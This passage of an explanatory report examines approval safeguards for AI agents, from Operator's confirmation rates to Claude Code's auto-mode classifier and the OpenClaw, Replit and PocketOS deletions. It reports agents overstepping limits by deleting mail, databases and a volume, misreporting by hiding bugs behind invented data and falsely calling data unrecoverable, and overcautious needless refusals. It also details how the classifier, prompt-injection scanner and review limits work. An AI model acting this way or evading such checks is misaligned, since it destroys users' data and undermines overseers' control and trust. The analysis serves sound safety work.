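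Some companies withdraw the promise instead. Hughes (2026) reports in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* that a car dealer withdrew its chatbot's offer because it was too generous. Withdrawing a promise does the least harm before the customer has spent money or turned down an alternative.

Aesthetify repaired its chatbot quickly. It switched the chatbot off after the association's warning letter, then added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist. It also added a keyword filter that suppressed the word in replies. The filter can also block true statements about doctors who hold the title, and it does not prevent false answers on other subjects. The ease of the repair also counted against the company. The judges reasoned that patients were bound to ask about qualifications, so the company should have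 prevented these answers before launching the chatbot.

### If the chatbot could pay the refund

Air Canada's chatbot could describe refunds but not issue them, so Moffatt's request went to employees, who refused it under the written policy. If the chatbot had been able to issue refunds using the same mistaken version of the policy, it would have refunded Moffatt and anyone else who asked, and the airline would have borne the loss. These customers would have had no reason to complain, so the airline would have had to find the error itself by comparing payments with the policy.

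The mistake would also be harder to undo than a wrong answer, which a company can easily correct until someone acts on it. The airline would have to charge the customer again to recover a refund, and the customer could reply that the airline's own system had promised and paid the money.

A payment is easier to check in advance than a written answer, because a request to the payment software has definite contents, such as a ticket number and an amount. An ordinary program could look up the flight and refuse a bereavement refund if the passenger had already flown, whatever the chatbot had written. Even this rule would need care, because Moffatt had bought two one-way tickets and applied between the flights. A check on each ticket would have blocked the first refund and allowed the second. For cases that a fixed rule cannot settle, the system could stop and ask an employee to confirm the payment.

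## Personal assistants that ask before acting

A personal assistant with access to someone's browser, email and payment card can spend money and write to other people, which Air Canada's chatbot could not do. Developers usually have the assistant ask its user before doing either. How well this protects the user depends on what happens when the assistant fails to ask.

### Operator and ChatGPT agent

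OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 as a research preview for a limited group of users. It read screenshots of a web browser and used the mouse and keyboard as a person would, for example to order groceries. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Operator was supposed to ask before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. It was supposed to refuse share trading, banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as deciding on a job application.

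For some steps, the user had to do more than approve or refuse. When a website required a password or card number, Operator handed control of the browser to the user and took no screenshots while the user typed. On email services and other sites where a mistake could do more damage, OpenAI used a "watch mode" that paused Operator whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025 and could also run code, carry out long research tasks and read files from connected services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes much the same safeguards. Once the agent logged in to an email or bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task. The agent was supposed to refuse gambling, purchases of regulated goods and transfers between financial accounts.

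AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue of agents hosted by MIT, notes that the agent needed the user's input to check out a shopping cart but could sometimes go ahead if the user did not answer a request for feedback. Sheridan and Verplank's scale places these two arrangements at levels 5 and 6 respectively. Going ahead without an answer is reasonable for the layout of a slide, but not for a payment.

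### How often the models asked

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave Operator's model 100 tasks resembling those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder set for the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food delivery.

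OpenAI then tested the model with its safeguards on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. The model asked for confirmation 92% of the time, on average, when it was needed. OpenAI estimates that safeguards, mainly confirmations, cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Confirmations alone could achieve that only if users caught nearly every error they were asked to approve, which is a lot to expect of people who see many approval prompts.

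The system card for ChatGPT agent compares it with two versions of Operator, built on different OpenAI models.

| Result reported in July 2025 | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked before an action that needed confirmation | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |

OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures came from limitations of the test. ChatGPT agent did much better on the most critical actions, asking every time before completing a financial transaction or changing who could open a document, and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message. These results matter more than the average, since failing to ask about a payment does far more harm than failing to ask about a calendar entry. They also partly make up for the weaker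 refusals in the table, because an agent that wrongly accepts a transfer may still stop before completing it.

All these figures measure only whether a model asks when it should, so a model that asked before every click would score 100%, even though its user would soon stop reading the questions. Operator's caution did lead to needless refusals, which it avoided only 55% of the time on a standard set of chat prompts, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. OpenAI acknowledges that it made the first release especially cautious.

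The 2025 rates cannot be assumed to apply to OpenAI's current personal agents, which run on a later model and do a different kind of work. OpenAI has marked the product's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), as outdated. The company still examines user confirmations during computer use, with a section on them in both its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, and its card for GPT-5.6, from July.

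### Dots and ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026, a few weeks after Meta introduced Muse, a rival also meant to act across people's apps. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a Dot as an always-on agent with its own cloud computer and browser and access to more than 4,000 apps. In one OpenAI demonstration, a Dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals with prices. The user picks one, and the Dot prepares the order and waits for approval before placing it.

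Watch mode would defeat the purpose of an always-on agent, which is meant to work while its user is away. OpenAI instead limits what a Dot can do unprompted. According to Keverenge, its proactive background research uses only tools that can read information but not change it. Users can write Custom Rules that block particular actions or require approval for them, and can follow and redirect the work in an activity view. Users must always change passwords themselves. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists "a separate check before dots act".

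Purchases have an additional safeguard. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a payment service that requires a security check for every purchase and never gives the agent the real card details. Steele (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The service substitutes a payment token for the card number. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that on 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan and extended Wallet to Plus subscribers in the United States.

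### Instruction and enforcement

Wallet's security check and the question Operator is trained to ask look alike on the screen, but they fail differently. A model that has been trained to ask, or told to by a user, may still output the tool call for the purchase instead of the question, and the harness then carries out the purchase. With an enforced check like Wallet's, software outside the model holds the action until the user agrees. The model can still propose the wrong kettle or describe it misleadingly, but it cannot complete the payment without the user's agreement.

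A model may fail to ask because it does not recognise that a step is consequential, or because of a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them as if they came from its user. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios, all of which had worked on some earlier version. The model was susceptible to 62% of them without safeguards, 47% with written instructions alone, and 23% in the final version, which OpenAI had made more robust. OpenAI judged only one of the remaining cases truly concerning, and a separate monitor caught it.

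OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. But in a note added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". A gate outside the model is useful because it does not depend on the model's reliability.

To enforce approval, the outside software must be able to tell which actions to hold. This is easy when the agent calls a payment tool with an amount and a recipient. But an agent that works through a browser may send only a mouse click at a point on the screen, which could open a photograph or place an order. Operator therefore depended heavily on the model to recognise a purchase. Wallet avoids this problem by controlling the means of payment, but it can protect only payments that go through it. If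 an agent is logged in to a shop that already holds the user's card number, another safeguard has to stop the order.

### The OpenClaw email deletion

In a well-known case, an instruction to ask before acting failed with OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own computers and direct through messaging apps. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, gave it access to her email and described the result in posts on X. She had told it to check her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she approved. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

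Her real inbox was much larger. Working through it produced more text than the model could handle at once, so OpenClaw replaced the earlier conversation with a shorter version, as Codex does. According to Yue, the shorter version left out her instruction to wait. The agent still had the task of clearing the inbox and permission to delete mail, and it began deleting messages in bulk.

Yue saw this on her phone and sent several messages telling the agent to stop, but it carried on. She ran to the Mac mini hosting it and ended its processes. The messages were text that the model had to read and follow for them to work, whereas ending the processes stopped the agent regardless of what the model produced next.

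When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did, that it had violated the instruction, and that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. This reply is hard to reconcile with her explanation, but a language model's account of its own actions is poor evidence of what caused them. It is unclear how much mail she restored. Most of the emails were probably recoverable, because archiving only removes a message from the inbox and mail services commonly keep trashed messages for some weeks.

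The agent also saved the rule about asking first in its long-term memory. A saved rule is less likely to disappear when the conversation is shortened, but the model may still fail to follow it. A narrower permission would have been safer. Gmail, for example, lets users allow outside software to read mail but not change it. An agent with only that permission could still have suggested deletions after losing its instructions, but Gmail would have blocked any attempt to carry them out. Another Gmail permission lets software move mail to the trash but not delete it permanently, which leaves time to restore it.

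The successful trial on a small inbox did little to reveal the risk, because the conversation never grew long enough for OpenClaw to shorten it. A better trial would have used a copy of the full inbox and tested whether Yue could stop the agent from her phone. OpenAI runs persistent agents like OpenClaw internally in a sandbox, with automated review and trusted control services.

### Delayed sending

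Deleted mail can often be recovered from a trash folder, but once a sent message reaches the recipient's server, the sender no longer controls that copy. The "undo" button in many mail programs works only because the program has not sent the message yet. Gmail holds each message for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, depending on the user's settings. Pressing "undo" during that time cancels the sending and turns the message back into a draft.

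A half-minute delay is long enough for someone who spots a typing error just after pressing "send", but it does little for a person whose agent writes to a customer at three in the morning. An agent's messages need a longer delay, perhaps until its user has had time to review a list of them. As with Stripe's refunds, the delay also has to apply to messages sent through the route the agent uses, not just those sent with the button on a person's screen.

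A delay takes less effort from the user than an approval prompt, but it gives weaker protection because the message goes out if the user does nothing. Delay therefore works well for routine replies, where most messages are fine and a late one would be a nuisance. For a resignation letter or a message containing someone's medical details, it is safer to wait for the user's approval. A delay can also work for purchases if the shop allows time to cancel before it packs the order.

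### The case for fewer questions

Frequent questions can make an assistant hardly worth using. Futurism compared using Operator to supervising a grandparent on Facebook, because it was slow, got stuck and stopped to ask for usernames and passwords. One user it quoted also had the opposite complaint, that Operator "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to". Asking fewer questions would not have fixed that, because the problem was when Operator asked.

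Asking for approval less often may also improve safety, because a weaker safeguard that users keep may do more good than a stricter one they turn off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues that constant approvals in Codex frustrate users until they switch to Full Access, a mode in which the software enforces no limits. In the paper's illustration of OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user under manual approval, but only three did with an automated reviewer, a separate model that judges actions in place of a person.

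That evidence comes from coding agents, which mostly work in a sandbox that contains their mistakes. Many of the 720 interruptions would have been for mundane network requests or small scripts. A personal assistant's purchases and messages affect other people immediately. The user may be able to return the wrong shoes, but cannot take back a private message once someone has read it. Wallet preserves existing card protections for eligible disputes, which can compensate the user for some bad purchases, but a dispute takes longer than reading the total before paying. The argument for fewer questions is therefore strongest for searching, reading and drafting, and weakest for the final step, which commits the user.

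Steele reports that OpenAI wants users to delegate more of their purchases over time. A proposal in Fortune (2026) describes how this could work without relying on the model to keep track of its limits. The user would approve a rule once, such as groceries up to $80 a week, and the agent's provider would put it in a digitally signed record. At checkout, the retailer would compare the purchase with that record and refuse anything outside it, even if the agent had broader access to the account. A bank transfer could still require a new confirmation, and an agent that handed the job to another agent could not give it more authority than it had itself. The scheme depends on retailers agreeing to run the check, and some currently ban AI agents from their sites.

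## Claude Code's move from human approval to automated review

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before changing a file or running a command. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a separate model makes most of these decisions, and in August it began making auto mode the default. Anthropic argues that people approve almost everything, so an automated reviewer protects them better. Its evidence is strong for people who click through prompts in long sessions, but much weaker for people who review carefully and for requests that don't state the task's limits.

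### Prompts, the sandbox and the skip option

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, describes Claude Code's original design as read-only by default. The agent could read files in the folder where the user started it, but needed approval to edit them, run a command or read files elsewhere.

Frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of prompts when auto mode launched. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code for Enterprise*, users who wanted fewer prompts could turn on a sandbox enforced by the operating system. But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and a task that needs access to the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Users could instead start Claude Code with the "dangerously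 skip permissions" option, which removed every prompt without adding another check.

Anthropic's internal incident log includes cases where Claude went beyond what the user had authorised while trying to finish a task. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager. In one case, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared server. It also uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a production database, one that a live service depends on.

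From 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen a different setting, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that by November auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Non-interactive runs, such as those a script launches, still start in manual mode.

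### How auto mode sorts actions

Auto mode sends only some actions to its automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier. It sorts them into three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written, for example one that allows a code formatter.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control, which keeps a history of the files. That history contains only the states someone has saved to it, so it may not help if the agent overwrites unsaved work.
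3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project folder.

Some users had written very broad rules, such as one allowing any Python program. A Python program can delete files or send data, so this rule would let the agent bypass the classifier almost entirely. Auto mode suspends such rules and restores them when the user switches to another mode.

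The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter outputs only "block" or "allow" and is instructed to block when in doubt. Allowed actions run immediately. When the filter outputs "block", the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the fast filter, so the slower stage adds little overhead.

At launch, the classifier's instructions contained more than twenty rules about what to block, covering irreversible data loss, leaks to outsiders, weakened security and attempts to bypass other people's review. They also listed narrow exceptions and required the classifier to check whether the user had authorised the specific action. For example, if a user asks the agent to clean up old branches, the classifier should stop it from deleting branches on the shared server, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

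Anthropic has since added "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve even if the user asks, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. The user can still take these actions by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could write a persuasive but false justification, such as a claim that the user had already approved the step. It also removes the results of tool calls, since prompt injections enter through web pages and files. A separate scanner checks those results and adds a warning for the agent if they contain suspicious instructions.

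Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs to the classifier. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when the inputs included the agent's explanations and the tool results. With tool calls alone, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked some actions the user had plainly requested.

If the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier's restricted view keeps it from telling whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. Scripts already in the project are a bigger problem, because the classifier receives only their file names. It can examine a script that the agent has just written, since the text appears in a tool call.

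*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 102 tasks in which a routine command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With auto mode's reviewer, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. The study used another company's agent and replaced the classifier with an OpenAI model, so the figure does not measure the product that Anthropic ships, although the reviewer lacks the same information in both cases.

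Their alternative, Caper, saves the state of an isolated environment, runs the command there and gives the reviewer a summary of what changed. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the saved state. Replacing the built-in classifier with Caper, with the same agent and reviewer model, reduced the harm to 6.9%. Caper blocked 2.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Rollback cannot retrieve data that has left the environment, so Caper cuts off the network during the trial run.

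### When control returns to a person

When auto mode blocks an action, it usually does not interrupt the user. It gives the agent the reason and instructs it to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. In one internal case, after an upload to a company drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

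After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it shuts down instead. These limits are meant to stop an agent from trying variations until one is allowed. They also keep the effect of a false alarm small, because a single mistaken block usually means only one more attempt.

An agent may also pass part of its work to a helper agent. The first agent's instruction looks to the helper like a request from the user, so the classifier checks the task before the agent hands it over. When the helper finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did and adds a warning to the results if something looks wrong. The classifier does not discard the results or reverse the helper's actions.

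### The March test results

Anthropic published these error rates at the launch:

| Classifier | False alarm rate, 10,000 real calls | Miss rate, 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reduces false alarms from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 calls, but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because frequent false alarms would have made long tasks impractical.

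In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

The 17% is a rough estimate based on about nine of 52 actions, and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

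Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

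### The experiment with 1,053 testers

For its August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The software never ran the command, even if the tester approved it.

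The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped six that auto mode allowed. These figures imply that testers and auto mode both stopped 137 commands and that neither stopped 110.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
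|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | **143** | **910** | **1,053** |

If either the tester or auto mode could veto a command, they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands (137 + 800 + 6). Adding the tester's veto to auto mode raises the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers were also less useful as a backup than their overall rate suggests. They stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. People and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some looked harmless to both.

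Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

Another likely cause is that the prompt shows a command but not its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging or exposing files, links 105 of them to failures in user review. In 80 reports the user had allowed actions to run automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

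Anthropic's usage data shows a similar lack of scrutiny. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks, so they do seem to engage more with a plan, which describes the work in terms they care about. But users may reject a plan because it is too complicated or solves the wrong problem, so the 39% does not show how many of a plan's dangerous steps they would notice.

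The 97% approval rate is also weak evidence of carelessness by itself, because most commands are harmless. If one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them.

### How far the August results apply

Anthropic makes Claude Code and benefits if customers let it work longer without interruption. Having an outside company record the testers' decisions reduces the risk of miscounting, but the dangerous commands may still have happened to be easy for the classifier to catch. If the study repeated a small set of commands, the classifier's 1,053 results would also be less informative than results from 1,053 different commands.

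The testers had little reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. A mistaken approval could not destroy a week of their work or take down their employer's website. They also lacked a developer's knowledge of which folders and servers matter. Developers working on their own code may do better, although the experiment cannot show by how much.

The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 1,053. The March false alarm rate of 0.4% suggests that auto mode doesn't block indiscriminately, but that rate comes from an earlier version of the classifier and from Anthropic employees.

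Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

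The result is consistent with auto mode being safer but cannot establish it, because users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Some may have chosen manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends, and that alone would produce more serious harm in the manual group. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, for example, the same percentages would mean about six seriously harmful sessions in manual mode and seven in auto mode.

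### Independent studies of human approval

Independent research confirms that many developers approve actions without much scrutiny. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that careful checking defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

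Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code, 61% often approved actions this way. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to do so (70%) than those who did not (43%), so awareness of the risks does not seem to be enough to change behaviour.

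Both surveys rely on volunteers' self-reports, so they cannot confirm the 13.6%. An experiment outside software development suggests that people can do considerably better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned tasks.

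People who reviewed each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. They had only 18 decisions and read plain-language descriptions, which may have helped. The actions were also far milder than the commands in Anthropic's experiment, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

In a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant. The ten included all seven cases of overreach, but participants blocked 53.9% of these and approved the rest. When an automated reviewer refers an action to a person, whether it is blocked still depends on that person's answer.

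A third group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. These rules blocked only about 40% of the overreach. The group had mostly chosen "ask me" over a firm yes or no, and they usually agreed when the assistant asked.

### Requests with unstated limits

Automated reviewers have particular trouble when a user does not say what the agent may act on. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Many of the requests were vague. In one, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose, and it tried to delete a colleague's.

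Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of 24 actions that fell outside the intended limits, Codex's missed 78 of 84 and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35. Claude Code's reviewer also blocked 37% of permitted actions, not far below its 46% rate for forbidden ones. Its results varied when the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions, with 10 missed in one run and 16 in another.

These miss rates are much higher than Anthropic's because the task was different. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products, neither the user's request nor the earlier results contained the rule that made the action wrong, so even a careful person other than the user could not have known it.

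When one sentence was added to the request stating whose files the agent could change and where, Claude Code's miss rate on the same actions fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. Codex's miss rate fell from 92% to between 20% and 26%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs.

Using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the reviewer helped less. Claude Code missed only one of the 24 actions, but the model had refused every request that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

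### OpenAI's and Cursor's reviewers

Codex's automated reviewer examines an action only when the agent asks to leave its sandbox. In an illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer refused seven of 720 such requests, and the agent found a safer alternative for four of those seven.

OpenAI reports that its reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. Anthropic's missed 17%, but this does not show that OpenAI's is better, because OpenAI invented its cases and Anthropic took its cases from real sessions. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers tricked OpenAI's reviewer into approving some commands. They also warn that it cannot protect against a model that hides its intentions or does harm inside the sandbox, where actions are not reviewed.

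Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, launched its own reviewer in June 2026 and made it the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that this reviewer can open files before it decides. It could therefore read a script that Claude Code's classifier would know only by name, although text inside the files might also mislead it. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption. These figures show that it is convenient, but its safety is hard to judge without knowing how often it allows harmful actions.

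Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to compare Claude Code and Codex on 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against the current Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. Most of this difference came from the underlying models. Without a reviewer, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had very few left to stop. Codex's reviewer reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

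### Interrupting instead of approving

People can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published shortly before auto mode launched, found that experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops. Users who had reached 750 sessions also let the agent run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for those with fewer than 50.

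Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, not a loss of interest. That is plausible, but people most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Preventing a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 34% said they intervene when an agent is about to run a risky command, but 65% said they intervene because it has misunderstood the task.

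Interrupting works well when an agent spends twenty minutes on the wrong solution, but it does little against a deletion that takes less than a second. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, so users also have fewer reasons to look at the screen.

The February study also examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' own software had requested from Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, and checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. Humans appeared to be involved in 67% of calls for the most complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest.

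The 0.8% still amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. The estimate is uncertain because a deletion may be reversible from backups that the conversation doesn't show. Some of the riskiest calls may also have been security tests with no real consequences. If the figure is roughly right, people could review each irreversible action without being prompted about the rest.

### High-stakes changes

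Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when working on live systems and checks each tool call by hand. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. Anthropic chose these customers for publication, so their accounts illustrate ways to combine automated and human review but don't show how well they work.

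The experiment in which people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands does not necessarily count against this advice. An engineer who switches to manual approval for one risky change expects danger, knows the system and has few prompts to read, none of which was true of the testers. Nobody has measured how many dangerous commands such an engineer would catch.

Switching modes also removes the classifier's veto, which would be useful even to a careful engineer. It would be safer to keep the classifier running and also require a person's approval for selected actions. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, did something close to this when he set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people and let the classifier review the rest.

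## The Replit and PocketOS database deletions

In the two incidents below, agents deleted production databases, whereas the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment never ran. Both owners believed for a time that their data was gone, but they recovered it.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build business software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app for it on Replit, a service where people describe the software they want in plain language and an AI agent writes and runs the code.

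| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July (day 4 of the project) | Lemkin begins posting about the work on X |
| 17 July (day 8) | He complains that the agent is hiding bugs behind invented data and reports |
| 18 July (day 9) | He finds that the agent has deleted the production database, and it tells him that nobody can restore it |
| 19 July | He tries a rollback anyway and recovers the data |
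| 20 July | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, calls the deletion unacceptable and promises a refund |

TechTarget gives the dates of the early posts. The date of the recovery is less certain because it comes from a short news summary, Particle.news' *Replit CEO Apologizes and Rolls Out Guardrails After AI Deleted Production Database*.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to Tom's Hardware, his instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce one.

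The agent could reach the live data because the app used one database for both development and real users, which Lemkin had not expected. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after some of its queries returned no results. The agent deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

The agent then said it had destroyed every version of the database. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent was wrong because it had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice, ran the rollback and recovered everything. If he had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding the database by hand.

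### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using an agent in the code editor Cursor that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the service. PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway on a volume, which is roughly a virtual disk.

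Crane describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It searched for an API token, a string that works as a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single "volumeDelete" request, and the volume was deleted in nine seconds.

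| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April | The agent deletes the production volume, and Crane alerts Railway on X within ten minutes |
| Saturday 25 April | PocketOS runs on a three-month-old backup, and Crane publishes his account more than 30 hours after the deletion |
| Sunday 26 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data |
| Friday 1 May | Railway's changelog announces a 48-hour delay for deletions made through its API |

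On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The firms that had joined PocketOS most recently had no accounts in the old backup, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

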